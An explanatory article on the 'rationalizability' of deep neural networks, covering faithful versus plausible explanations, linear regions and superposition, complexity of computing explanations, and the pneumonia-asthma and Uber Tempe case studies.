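# Rationalizability of deep neural networks: what it means to explain a model's output when lives depend on it

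## What rationalizability means and where the term comes from

In artificial intelligence, rationalizability means that people can interpret and logically explain a model's workings and outputs, including its confidence in each output. The word applies mostly to deep neural networks, the trained models behind most current image recognition, speech recognition and chat systems. These networks often predict very well, but the people who build and use them usually cannot follow how a network got from an input to an output. This matters much more when the output is a diagnosis or a signal to a car to brake than when it is a film recommendation.

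Yew-Soon Ong and Abhishek Gupta, who both worked at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, gave the goal this name in *AIR5* (2018). The paper is a short research agenda that sets five goals for the field, each beginning with the letter R, and lists rationalizability first. The other four are resilience (accuracy that survives tampering with the inputs or the training data), reproducibility (results that other researchers can obtain again), realism (skill at recognizing and expressing human emotion) and responsibility (ethics built into the system). The journal version appeared in 2019 in *IEEE Transactions on Emerging Topics in Computational Intelligence*. The 2018 text gives rationalizability three paragraphs, with no experiment and no proposal for measuring it, so the paper is better read as the source of a name and a rough definition than as a theory.

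### What a deep neural network computes

A neural network is a long piece of arithmetic. Its building block, the node, takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple fixed function. With inputs x₁ to xₙ, weights w₁ to wₙ and a constant b, the node's output is

f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

A common choice of f turns every negative sum into zero and leaves positive sums unchanged. The nodes form layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. A network with many layers is called "deep". The network's initial inputs must be numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an X-ray or a patient's age and blood pressure.

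The weights are set automatically, through training. Training starts with random weights, runs examples with known answers through the network, measures how far each output is from the right answer, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After many rounds, the weights settle at values that give good answers on the training examples. AlexNet, a well-known image-recognition network from 2012, has 62 million weights, according to *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues, 2020). Current language models have far more.

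The output is numbers too, and the designers decide what they represent. It might be a probability that a patient will die, a score for each of twenty diagnoses, a steering angle or, in a language model, a score for every word that could come next. Ong and Gupta write "output / prediction / decision" as if these were much the same thing, but the decision often happens outside the network. For example, the network outputs 0.8, and the patient is admitted to intensive care because a doctor judges that number high enough or because it exceeds a cut-off the hospital chose. A full explanation of what happened to the patient would have to cover that step.

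### The definition and its two parts

Ong and Gupta start from the complaint that deep networks are black boxes. A black box is a model whose path from input to output people cannot follow, either because it is too complex or because its owner keeps it secret. Deep networks are black boxes mainly because they are complex, and *Understanding Idealization and Explainable AI* adds that training produced them and no programmer wrote them. The programmer who wrote a line of ordinary software can explain its purpose, but nobody chose the individual weights of a deep network.

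As a remedy, Ong and Gupta propose that AI systems should have "the ability to be rationalized (interpreted / logically explained)". This definition is loose, and it combines two things that can differ. Interpreting a model means examining it and following what it does, but a logical explanation can come from elsewhere. A good physician could give an impeccable argument for a diagnosis that the network had reached in quite a different way. Ong and Gupta do not discuss this difference, though most of the later disagreement is about it.

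Ong and Gupta's second requirement for rationalizability is that a prediction come with a stated degree of uncertainty, because people can't judge from an explanation alone how much to rely on the prediction. If a network trained on X-rays of adults receives an X-ray of a small child, its explanation might be clear ("this region is unusually bright"), but the stated uncertainty should still be high because the training data included no such cases. In 2018, Ong and Gupta judged that deep networks did not yet provide satisfactory measures of uncertainty.

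Many networks output a score between 0 and 1 that looks like a statement of confidence, but the score comes from the same arithmetic as the rest of the output and can be high for no good reason. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers constructed images that looked like random noise to people, and networks classified them as familiar objects with 99.99% confidence. A useful statement of confidence has to be low for such images.

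Ong and Gupta say that the need for rationalizability "cannot be compromised" where lives are at stake, as in medical diagnosis and self-driving cars. In discussing responsibility at the end of the paper, they argue that a system has to be able to explain its actions if people are to judge it by ethical standards. They also take European data protection law to imply a "right to explanation".

### Interpretability and the two sources of explanation

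Researchers use different terms for much of this and do not agree on them. In its plainest sense, interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand how a model gets from input to output. Zhang and colleagues define it as "the ability to provide explanations in understandable terms to a human". Ideally, the explanations would be if-then rules, and the terms would come from the field in question. For a radiologist, those terms would be lungs and shadows rather than pixel values. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that most earlier papers had defined interpretability no further than "you will know it when you see it".

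Their own definition of interpretability is broad. Under it, the source code of the Linux operating system is interpretable, even though it might overwhelm a developer who tried to read it. Under a stricter test in the literature, a person must be able to run through the model's whole computation in their head in a short time, and Linux obviously fails that. The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) objects to using "interpretability" and "explainability" interchangeably, and reserves "explainability" for an active procedure that clarifies what goes on inside the model. Zhang and colleagues use the two words as synonyms, but the disagreement matters little.

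It matters where an explanation comes from. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) describes two routes, which nearly everyone in the field recognizes under one name or another. A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's output that a separate procedure produces after training. Without changing the network, the procedure probes it or fits a simpler model to its behaviour, then reports what seems to have driven the output. An inherently interpretable model is designed so that the computation that produces the output can itself be read as the explanation. The simplest sort is a score sheet that adds, for example, two points for age over 65 and three for low blood pressure. The sum is the prediction, and anyone can see where the points came from.

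One National University of Singapore project, led by Wynne Hsu and aimed at medical images, took both routes. Its results page, AI Singapore's *Rationalising Deep Learning Model Decisions*, describes a post-hoc method named FLEX, which looks for the visual features responsible for a network's decision and turns them into phrases. FLEX includes a score for how closely the phrases match what the network relied on, which the researchers needed because a well-written explanation can be wrong. The page also describes a network with an extra layer of concepts that people can recognize, whose decision is a weighted sum of those concepts.

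Suppose a network rates photographs of moles for melanoma and gives one of them a score of 0.92, with the caption "irregular border, uneven colour". The mole does have an irregular border, and a dermatologist would agree with the caption. But the score is high because there is a small ruler in the photograph, and in the training photographs doctors had often laid rulers beside the moles that worried them. If the ruler is cropped out, the score falls to 0.15. The caption is plausible, meaning that people find it convincing, but it is not faithful, meaning that it does not match what the model computed. The faithful explanation would be "there is a ruler in the picture". A ruler is no medical reason to suspect melanoma, so the doctor needs to know that it raised the score.

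A reader could judge the caption's plausibility just by reading it, but judging its faithfulness took an experiment on the network, in this case the cropping. A faithful explanation doesn't have to repeat all the arithmetic. *Understanding Idealization and Explainable AI* points to idealized models in science, which misrepresent the things they describe and still give real understanding of them. An explanation of the mole score can likewise leave out millions of multiplications, but it has to mention the ruler.

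### Two meanings of "to rationalize"

Ong and Gupta's term blurs this distinction. Merriam-Webster defines *rationalize* both as "to bring into accord with reason" and as "to provide plausible but untrue reasons for conduct". A hospital that asks for a rationalizable model presumably wants the real reasons for its outputs, but a supplier could technically satisfy the request with reasons that only sound good.

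This worry is practical, because AI researchers had already built a system of the second kind and named it accordingly. Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017), in *Rationalization*, proposed that an artificial agent should explain its behaviour as a person would explain the same behaviour. They asked twelve people to think aloud while playing *Frogger*, an arcade game in which the player steers a frog past cars and across floating logs, and collected 225 moves, each with a spoken reason. From these they wrote a grammar that could generate more such sentences, and they trained a translation network to turn a game situation into a sentence. On three versions of the game map, the network's sentence matched the right rule of the grammar 69% to 80% of the time, against 17% to 20% for a baseline that always gave the most common kind of sentence. They also report that people found these explanations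 more satisfying than the alternatives, which included a robot that only announced its next move and one that displayed numbers.

The translation network received the board before and after the move and the move itself, but nothing about how the agent had picked the move. So the 69% to 80% measures how well a sentence fits the situation, and any match with the agent's actual computation would be a coincidence. Ehsan and colleagues acknowledge this. They argue that people often lack access to their own reasons too, make up plausible ones when pressed, and still give the listener some insight. They add that rationalizations are quick, and that other methods may have to supplement them when someone needs accuracy. That defence seems fair enough for a robot teammate in a game, but it would be a poor defence of the caption on the mole.

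"Rationalization" mostly keeps this unflattering meaning of a plausible reason, given after a decision, that may not have produced it. Some critics say that explanations of neural networks in general are rationalizations in this sense. For Ong and Gupta's purposes, rationalizability has to mean that the stated reason is the one that produced the output. They cite a rule-based system that had learned from hospital data that asthma makes pneumonia less deadly. People could catch this mistake because the rule they read was the rule the system used. If the system had instead generated plausible medical reasons for its outputs, they would have hidden the mistake.

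The word also has a meaning in game theory that is unrelated to explaining models. Since 1984, game theorists have called a strategy rationalizable if it is a best reply to some belief that a player could reasonably hold about what other rational players will do.

### How far the term has spread

The term has not spread far, and where it has, Ong was often involved. He led the team that wrote *A Foundational Research Capabilities Report on New Foundations of AI* (2023) for Singapore's National Research Foundation. The report lists "Rationalizable AI" as one of four foundations for the country's research, along with responsible, sustainable and synergistic AI. It divides rationalizable AI into explainability, interpretability and awareness of uncertainty, which keeps both parts of the 2018 definition.

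The formal definition in the 2023 document is odder. It requires behaviour that people can explain "as if a human had performed the behaviour", which is almost word for word how Ehsan and colleagues had defined AI rationalization, a form of explanation that need not be true. Yet the team also insists that people must be able to "fully understand and verify" what a system has learned before anyone uses it where lives are at risk, and a human-sounding story would not meet that requirement. The team also traces rationalizability to the rational agent of classical AI, a system that always picks the best action by some fixed measure. This is a separate idea, since a chess program can pick superb moves that nobody can explain.

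Hsu's project used the verb "rationalize" and arrived at the same pairing. Its description, AI Singapore's *Rationalizing Deep Learning Model Decisions*, lists two aims, "decision justification" and "decision confidence". The second is an estimate of the model's certainty, separate from the classification itself. In research on language processing, the survey *Rationalization for Explainable NLP* (2023) proposes a field of "Rational AI", in which a black-box system justifies its output in ordinary sentences. This proposal leaves open whether the justification has to be faithful.

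Most researchers say "interpretability" or "explainability" rather than "rationalizability", even close to where that term began. *Seven Pillars for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), by Cambria, Mao and colleagues, uses the two common words and counts a confidence score under interpretability, although three of its five authors worked at Ong's own university. *Safe AI for health and beyond* (2023) groups interpretability and uncertainty under transparency. Official bodies also use the common terms. According to *A Framework for Responsible AI Systems* (2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology asks for "explainable and interpretable" systems, and the European Commission's expert group on AI lists "explainability". The NUS College of Design and Engineering also used the common term when it announced *An explainable AI framework for scientific discovery and high-stakes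 applications* (2026). Nearly all the evidence on whether rationalizability is achievable therefore comes from people who never use the word.

Researchers disagree about how to reach this goal, and some doubt that it is the right one. Some would keep the most accurate network and attach post-hoc explanations to its outputs. Others would build inherently interpretable models from the start, at least where a mistake could kill someone. A third group wants to read the network's internal computation directly or, with language models, the reasoning the model writes before its answer. Still others would base trust on tested performance and stated uncertainty. GovInsider's *Beyond explainability* similarly argues that trust depends more on how people test, monitor and challenge a system than on whether they can see inside it.

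## Why a layered non-linear network resists explanation

Ong and Gupta attribute the opacity of deep networks to their "layered non-linear structure". The easiest way to see what that structure does is to start with a model that lacks it. In a linear model each input has one weight, and the output is the weighted sum. The score sheet with two points for age over 65 and three for low blood pressure is a linear model:

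y = 2x₁ + 3x₂

Here x₁ and x₂ are 1 if the finding is present and 0 if it is absent. Low blood pressure adds three points whatever the patient's age, so its weight is its effect on the score.

### What the layers do

The nodes in a network layer also compute weighted sums, but each passes its sum through a non-linear function. In most of the theory this is the function that turns negative sums into zero, called ReLU (short for "rectified linear unit"): ReLU(z) = max(0, z). If W is the table of all the weights in a layer and c is the list of constants, the layer turns its inputs x into

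h = ReLU(Wx + c)

With a second such layer and a weighted sum at the end, the network computes

y = W₃·ReLU(W₂·ReLU(W₁x + c₁) + c₂) + c₃

Without ReLU, a hundred stacked layers would be equivalent to a single linear model, because multiplying x by several tables of weights in a row is the same as multiplying it once by their product. ReLU prevents this because whether a node passes on its sum or outputs zero depends on all of its inputs together.

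Two nodes are enough to show what this does to explanation. Let a and b be two findings that are absent (0) or present (1), and let the network be

y = ReLU(a + b) − 2·ReLU(a + b − 1)

| a | b | ReLU(a + b) | ReLU(a + b − 1) | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The output is 1 when exactly one finding is present. Adding a raises the output by 1 if b is absent and lowers it by 1 if b is present, so a has no single effect. If half of all patients have b, the average effect of a is zero, which would suggest that a doesn't matter, although it changes the output for every patient. A feature attribution gives each input one score, so it has to rely on some convention in such cases.

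Yet this network is easy to explain in five words: "exactly one finding is present". Layers and non-linearity only rule out explanations that give each input one fixed number, so the difficulty of explaining real networks must come partly from their size and from what they learn in training.

### A patchwork of linear pieces

Suppose a and b can also take values in between, like the severity of a symptom. The two-finding network then behaves like a different linear model in each of three ranges of a + b. When a + b is below 0, both nodes output zero and y = 0. When it is between 0 and 1, only the first node is on, and y = a + b. When it is above 1, both are on, and y = 2 − a − b.

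Every ReLU network is linear as long as no node switches on or off, because the remaining operations are multiplication and addition. The inputs divide into regions, one for each combination of on and off nodes that can occur, and each region has its own linear formula. A network with n nodes has at most 2ⁿ combinations, a limit that *Bounding The Number of Linear Regions in Local Area for Neural Networks* (2020) calls trivial. The two-finding network has three regions rather than four because its second node can't be on while the first is off.

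How close real networks come to the ceiling is a question with a long literature. Depth raises the maximum a great deal: *On the Number of Linear Regions of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) recounts earlier work which concluded that deep networks can have exponentially more pieces than shallow ones with the same number of parameters. But the maximum turns out to be a poor guide to the typical case. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, proved that for random weights, under fairly mild conditions, the average number of pieces in a given volume is at most about

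(T × number of nodes)ᵈ / d!

where d is the number of inputs and T is a constant. Depth does not appear in the formula. They then trained networks on MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits, and counted the pieces in flat two-dimensional slices through the space of images. The count started near half the square of the number of nodes, which for 60 nodes is about 1,800, and changed little during training. It stayed close to its starting value even when they trained networks to memorize random labels, a task where more pieces should help. Their explanation is that a large number of pieces requires nodes that switch on and off many times as the input changes, and training by small steps rarely finds weights that do this.

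This is less encouraging for explanation than it sounds, because a slice has only two dimensions, while an MNIST image has 784 pixels. Hanin and Rolnick also note that a network with one hidden layer (a layer between input and output) of n nodes has 2ⁿ pieces for almost any choice of weights, provided it has no more nodes than inputs. With 60 nodes, that is more than a quintillion pieces. The 60,000 training images can fall into at most 60,000 of them, so nearly every piece contains no training image.

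Nobody can list the pieces of a realistic network, and even counting them is hard. *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) reports exact counts for MNIST networks with 22 hidden nodes, obtained by running a solver on a machine with 40 processors. In *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025) found six different definitions of a piece in use, which give between three and seven pieces for the same network with six hidden nodes. They prove that under all six definitions, exact counting is intractable in the worst case for networks with a single hidden layer. With two or more hidden layers, it is intractable even to tell whether a network has more than one piece or is equivalent to a linear model.

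Explaining a single piece is much easier than counting all the pieces. In *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*, Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018) run an input through the network, record which nodes are on, drop the rest, and multiply out the remaining weights. This produces a linear formula that gives exactly the network's output, plus a list of inequalities that mark where the formula holds. Any two inputs in the same piece get the same formula. The explanation is faithful by construction because it is the network's own arithmetic with the inactive parts left out.

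For the patient with both findings, the method gives y = 2 − a − b. The weight of −1 on each finding is correct, since removing either one raises the output from 0 to 1. But if both are removed, the formula gives 2 while the true output is 0, because the input has crossed into a piece with different weights. For a patient with a alone, a counts in favour. So a doctor who concluded from the first patient that a counts against in general would be wrong, even though the explanation for that patient was exact.

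Images make this worse, because one piece of the 60-node MNIST network has 784 weights and up to 60 inequalities, and the next image probably has a different set. The pieces may also be smallest where an explanation matters most. *Affine Geometry of Gaussian ReLU Networks via Conditional Kac-Rice Formulas* (2026) cites a report that late in training the pieces move away from the data and gather near the decision boundary, where the network's answer changes. If that holds generally, the formula for a borderline patient covers fewer similar patients than the formula for a clear case. Many current language models have no linear pieces, because they use smooth functions instead of ReLU and multiply internal values by one another.

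### What the hidden nodes represent

Some nodes in a network have a clear meaning, but many respond to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to explain the network by what its nodes detect. If one node responded to irregular borders and another to uneven colour, an explanation of a mole score could refer to those two nodes and skip the arithmetic. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a node in an image network that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. One concept can also be spread over many nodes. Researchers call this a distributed representation, meaning that the information is in the pattern across the nodes and not in any single node.

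Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, offered a reason why training would produce such nodes. Superposition means that a network represents more features than it has nodes to represent them with. The smallest case uses a single internal number h to store two findings:

h = a − b

A later layer can recover a as ReLU(h) and b as ReLU(−h). If only a is present, h is 1 and the recovered values are 1 and 0. If only b is present, h is −1 and they are 0 and 1. If both are present, h is 0 and the network loses both. This saves a node and works well as long as the two findings rarely occur together.

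In one experiment, small networks had to compress five features into two internal numbers and then reconstruct them. When all the features were present most of the time, the trained networks kept only the two most important. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, they kept all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon. If one corner lies on the horizontal axis, the first number goes up for three of the features and down for the other two. That number then has no clear meaning by itself, although each feature still has its own direction in the plane.

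These are toy networks, and the experimenters chose the features. In a large network, nobody knows in advance what the features are or how many there are, so some researchers use other models to decompose the network's internal activity into candidate features. Still, superposition means that reading a network node by node, the most natural approach, can fail even when the network represents sensible features.

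### Which questions a computer can answer

People can't follow the arithmetic, but perhaps a computer could follow it for them and report back. Whether it could do so in a practical amount of time is a question for complexity theory, which studies how the time needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. A problem counts as easy if some method solves every case in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the size. No such method is known for problems that are NP-hard, or hard for the related classes below, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

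In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020), Barceló, Monet and colleagues worked out how hard it is to compute three kinds of explanation for three kinds of model with yes/no inputs. In their example, a journal's software rejects a paper and its author wants to know why. One answer is the smallest change that would get the paper accepted. Another is a sufficient reason, a set of facts that settles the output whatever the rest of the paper is like, such as having more than ten pages and too small a font. A third is a proportion, such as what fraction of the papers that don't cite the journal are accepted.

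| Question about one output | Decision tree | Linear model | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that flips it? | easy | easy | hard (NP-complete) |
| Is this set of inputs a sufficient reason? | easy | easy | hard (coNP-complete) |
| What is the smallest sufficient reason? | hard (NP-complete) | easy | harder still (Σ₂ᵖ-complete) |
| If these inputs stay fixed, how many cases get a yes? | easy | hard (#P-complete) | hard (#P-complete) |

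Sufficient reasons are easier to check in a linear model than in a network. Suppose someone claims that three findings settle the output, whatever the values of 100 other yes/no inputs. Those inputs have 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, too many to try. For a linear model, it is enough to set each of them to the value that pushes hardest against the output and check whether the output flips. In a network, which value of a pushes against the output can depend on b, as in the two-finding example, so there is no obvious worst combination to try.

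The table shows that all four questions are hard for networks, but some are also hard for simpler models. The smallest sufficient reason is hard to find even for a decision tree, the usual example of a readable model. Counting cases is as hard for a linear model as for a network, though Barceló and colleagues show that good approximations are easy for linear models and not for networks. They also found that, under a standard type of assumption and with a limit on the size of the weights, finding the smallest change is strictly harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6.

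Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, prove that a single output can have exponentially many minimal sufficient reasons, which are sets of inputs that guarantee the output but would no longer do so if any one input were dropped. Take a rule that gives a yes if at least five of ten findings are present, and a patient who has all ten. Any five of the findings are a minimal sufficient reason, and there are 252 ways to choose five. An explanation that lists one of these sets is correct, but so is an explanation that lists any of the other 251. The rule is a simple linear model, so this ambiguity is not unique to neural networks.

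They also compared questions about one case with questions about the whole model. Only one minimal set of inputs suffices for every possible case. For networks, finding that set is hard, but less hard than finding the smallest reason for one output. Software that verifies properties of networks can find the set that suffices for every case with a number of checks proportional to the number of inputs. For linear models, by contrast, finding that set is hard, while finding the smallest reason for one output is easy.

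Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, find a wider gap between explaining a whole model and explaining a single output. They relax the definition of a reason so that it has to settle the output with, say, 95% probability instead of certainty, and they compute that probability over a fixed dataset. A minimal reason for the whole model then becomes easy to compute, even for a neural network. Computing one for a single output remains NP-hard, and they show that no method can guarantee a reason within any fixed factor of the smallest possible size. This is a problem in medicine, because a doctor treating a patient is asking about a single output. The guarantee for the whole model also depends on the dataset and doesn't cover a patient unlike anyone in it.

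Explaining an output by the smallest input change that would flip it is also difficult. In *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026) surveyed what is known about such explanations and found that they are hard to compute in many cases and, under certain assumptions, hard even to approximate. They think policymakers who want to regulate explanations should take this into account. A law that required such an explanation for every refused loan could require something that no supplier can reliably compute.

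These worst-case results all show that no method is fast for every network, but the network a hospital uses may be one of the tractable ones. Barceló and colleagues say that a better analysis would identify what makes a model hard to interpret in practice, and that their definition is not the definitive one. Their definition also doesn't consider whether a person could understand the model. No doctor could read a decision tree with a million branches, but it counts as easy in most of the table because the time a computer needs grows slowly with the size of the tree.

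### What is established and what is not

Discussions of opacity often conflate three claims that are supported by very different evidence: that a network's computation can be written down in full, that no person can take it in as a whole, and that it has no short, accurate summary.

A neural network's computation can be written down, since it consists of the weights and the formula for the layers. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that researchers can inspect any part of a trained network and still do not feel they understand how it tells a cat from a dog. They understand the code that trains the network much better, and for an object-recognition network that code can be under 100 lines long. Opacity in this sense is therefore not caused by missing information.

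No person can survey the computation of a network of practical size, because it has too many weights. Reading AlexNet's 62 million weights at one per second, without sleeping, would take about two years and yield only a list of numbers. This limit applies to people reading unaided, and we can infer little from it about what they could learn with good tools.

The claim about short summaries is only partly established. Some networks certainly have no short summary that is exactly true. A model with 20 yes/no inputs amounts to a table with about a million rows and a yes or no in each. There are far fewer short descriptions than possible tables, so fewer than one table in a thousand has a description more than ten bits shorter than the table itself. Barceló and colleagues prove that ReLU networks can reproduce any circuit of ANDs, ORs and NOTs, so every one of those tables has a network that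 computes it.

But a trained network is very different from a table picked at random, because training data have patterns. The piece counts suggest that training reaches functions much simpler than the architecture allows. Lillicrap and Kording compare two games. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, but three rules are enough to play it without ever losing. Nobody has found such a short list for Go. They suspect that recognizing everyday objects is more like Go, because most of what a network needs to know comes from a complicated world. People know that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns carry them, but no general principle implies these facts. Lillicrap and Kording also report that researchers could not readily compress networks trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 parameters, and that people could not make sense of even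 the compressed versions. These results suggest that no short summary exists, but they don't prove it. Lillicrap and Kording leave the question open and say that researchers might look for a proof that such a summary is impossible.

A doctor rarely needs a summary of the whole network. A short statement about one output can be true even if the whole network has no short description. In the case of the mole, "there is a ruler in the picture" was such a statement.

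Ong and Gupta write that the layered structure makes it "exceeding difficult (if not impossible)" to interpret unambiguously why an input leads to an output. "Exceeding difficult" is a fair description, at least for answers that come with a guarantee, but "impossible" is too strong. For a ReLU network, computing the exact local formula takes little more work than running the network. With yes/no inputs, even the smallest sufficient reason can in principle be found by trying every combination, though with 100 inputs this would take longer than a human lifetime. An unambiguous interpretation also requires a single correct answer to the question why. The patient with ten findings has 252 minimal reasons under a rule that fits in one sentence, so removing the layers would not provide that answer either.

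## What medicine and driving ask of an explanation

Ong and Gupta give two examples of fields where lives are at stake, medicine and driving. Each has a well-documented case. In medicine, the developers of a pneumonia model from the 1990s judged it too dangerous to use. In driving, a test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The two cases called for very different explanations.

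### The pneumonia model

In the mid-1990s, US researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients doctors could safely treat at home. For *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (1997), Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues used the records of 14,199 adults from 78 hospitals, about 11% of whom had died. Clinical experts chose 46 facts about each patient, including age, blood pressure, X-ray findings and whether the patient had asthma. The researchers trained eight kinds of model on 9,847 of the patients and tested them on the other 4,352.

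One of the eight models was a neural network, small by current standards, with eight hidden nodes and about 600 weights. Another was a set of if-then rules, and a third was logistic regression, a standard statistical method that turns a weighted sum into a probability. Because the aim was to send people home, the researchers measured how many of the patients each model predicted would survive had died. The eight models' death rates were within one percentage point of each other. At the most cautious setting, nearly every model identified about 435 patients as safe, of whom one or two died. The researchers estimated that they would need between 27,000 and 2.6 million patients to show a reliable difference between logistic regression and any of the other models.

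The 1997 paper doesn't mention the finding that made the project famous. In 2015 Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, reported that the rule-learning program had produced this rule from one of the project's datasets:

HasAsthma(x) ⇒ LowerRisk(x)

According to the rule, pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients, although doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, recalls that the team asked the project's doctors about it, and they thought the pattern was probably real. Hospitals usually admitted asthmatics with pneumonia at once, often straight to intensive care, and asthmatics may also notice breathing trouble earlier and seek help sooner. The doctors judged that this faster, more intensive care lowered asthmatics'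 death rate below that of other patients. Neither account reports a test of this explanation, but it is hard to think of a better one.

The rule correctly predicted what happened to patients under the usual care, and Caruana points out that an insurer estimating its costs would want a model to use it. But using the rule to send asthmatics home could have been deadly, because they would have lost the care that had kept them alive. Testing the model on more patients from the same hospitals would not have exposed the problem, since those patients had received the same care. The rule violates an assumption that Cooper and colleagues had stated in 1997, that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. A trial that randomly sent patients home or to hospital could have tested this assumption, but they considered such a trial unethical.

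The team decided not to use the neural network. They reasoned that if the rules contained the asthma pattern, the network must have learned it too. Caruana and colleagues say the team knew several ways to fix this, such as retraining the network without the asthmatics, but was more worried about what else the network might have learned. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also get aggressive treatment, and the network could then have learned to send them home. The team chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned the asthma pattern, but it had a single weight for asthma, which they could set to zero or make positive.

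Evidence from two decades later supports their caution. Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model on data from the 14,199 patients, and it also gave a lower risk to people with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, perhaps again because they got faster and better care. Nobody had noticed these patterns in the 1990s, even though the project had a model made of readable rules. Each set had between 90 and 427 rules, so people could easily have missed a dangerous one, and Caruana says the program had not learned any rules about chest pain or heart disease.

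But nobody seems to have checked whether the network had learned the asthma pattern. The team could have run each test patient through the network twice, once with asthma and once without, and compared the scores. Neither the 1997 paper nor the 2015 one reports such a test. It would only have found a problem that somebody already suspected, so it would not have settled the worry about pregnant women and other unknown groups.

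The team also gave up little accuracy on the 14,199 patients, where the neural network's AUC was only about 0.02 higher than logistic regression's. AUC, the measure Caruana and colleagues use, is the probability that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random patient who survived (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). They also report a larger gap, 0.86 against 0.77, but it overstates what the team gave up on these patients. It must come from the project's other dataset, which Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005) describe in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*. That dataset had just 2,287 patients, and the models had to predict severe complications and some intensive care admissions as well as deaths. Still, Cooper, Abraham and colleagues argue that pneumonia is so common and costly that even small gains in prediction are likely to improve care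 significantly. A hospital that rejects the better model because it is unreadable may also be harming patients.

Ong and Gupta get the main point of the case right, that the network was kept out of use because people could not examine it, but they are less reliable on the details. They cite the 1997 paper when they call neural networks seemingly the most accurate models, though that paper found all eight models nearly equal in accuracy. They write that a rule-based system "was later found" to learn the asthma rule, but it did so within the same project. They also call the rule "patently dubious" without mentioning the intensive care that explains it. A reader could conclude that the program had simply made a mistake, when it had learned a true pattern that was dangerous for the intended use.

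### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running experimental driving software from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. An operator in the driver's seat was supposed to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents without assigning blame, reconstructed the crash. The timeline below combines the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) with two news summaries of its findings, *Blind Spot* and an article by Smart Cities Dive.

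| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 9.9 | The car is going 35 mph and starts to speed up because the speed limit has risen |
| 5.6 | The car, now at 44 mph, detects the woman by radar, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.6 to 1.5 | The software changes its classification several times |
| 1.5 | She is partly in the car's lane; the software treats her as a stationary object and plans to steer around her |
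| 1.2 | The software now classifies her as a moving bicycle, registers an emergency and holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | An alert sounds and the car starts to slow down gently |
| 0.02 | The operator starts to steer left |
| 0 | The car hits the woman at 39 mph |

The changes of classification mattered because the software ignored an object's past positions whenever its class changed. Otherwise, it predicted movement by combining those positions with a goal typical of the class, such as "vehicles in a lane keep going along the lane". It classed objects it could not identify as "other" and treated them as standing still. The woman was walking steadily towards the car's path, but the software discarded the evidence of this each time it reclassified her.

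The NTSB found that Uber's software never correctly classified the woman as a pedestrian, although Smart Cities Dive listed "pedestrian" among the labels the software had tried. Smart Cities Dive also reported that the car failed to stop because Uber had not programmed it to react to jaywalkers, but that explanation is too simple. The software did not assume that a pedestrian away from a crosswalk meant to cross, but it could predict a crossing from the person's movement as long as it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian.

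Uber deliberately built in the braking delay because it was worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. When avoiding a collision required hard braking, the software waited one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. It did not alert the operator when the delay began. After the delay, it braked as hard as its limits allowed only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed down gradually, without braking hard to soften the impact.

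At 44 mph a car covers about 20 metres per second, so the woman was more than 100 metres away when the software first detected her. Even within Uber's limits on braking, the car could have stopped in about 40 metres. When the software registered the emergency, she was only about 20 metres away, and stopping would have taken roughly 35.

Uber had also switched off Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking. The NTSB still concluded that the probable cause was the operator looking at her phone instead of the road. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor safety culture, the pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

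This is a good explanation of the crash, and nobody had to examine the inside of a neural network to get it. The investigators used a description of the system's design and time-stamped logs of what the software detected, how it labelled each object and what it planned to do. The explanation doesn't depend on knowing why the software mistook a woman with a bicycle for a vehicle. Better labels would have helped, but so would keeping an object's past positions regardless of its label, a change Uber made after the crash. Uber also allowed the software to brake hard to make a collision less severe. It told the NTSB that the new software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact, according to Fortune (2019). Uber already knew the details of this crash when it made that claim, so the claim is weak evidence of how the software would handle a different situation.

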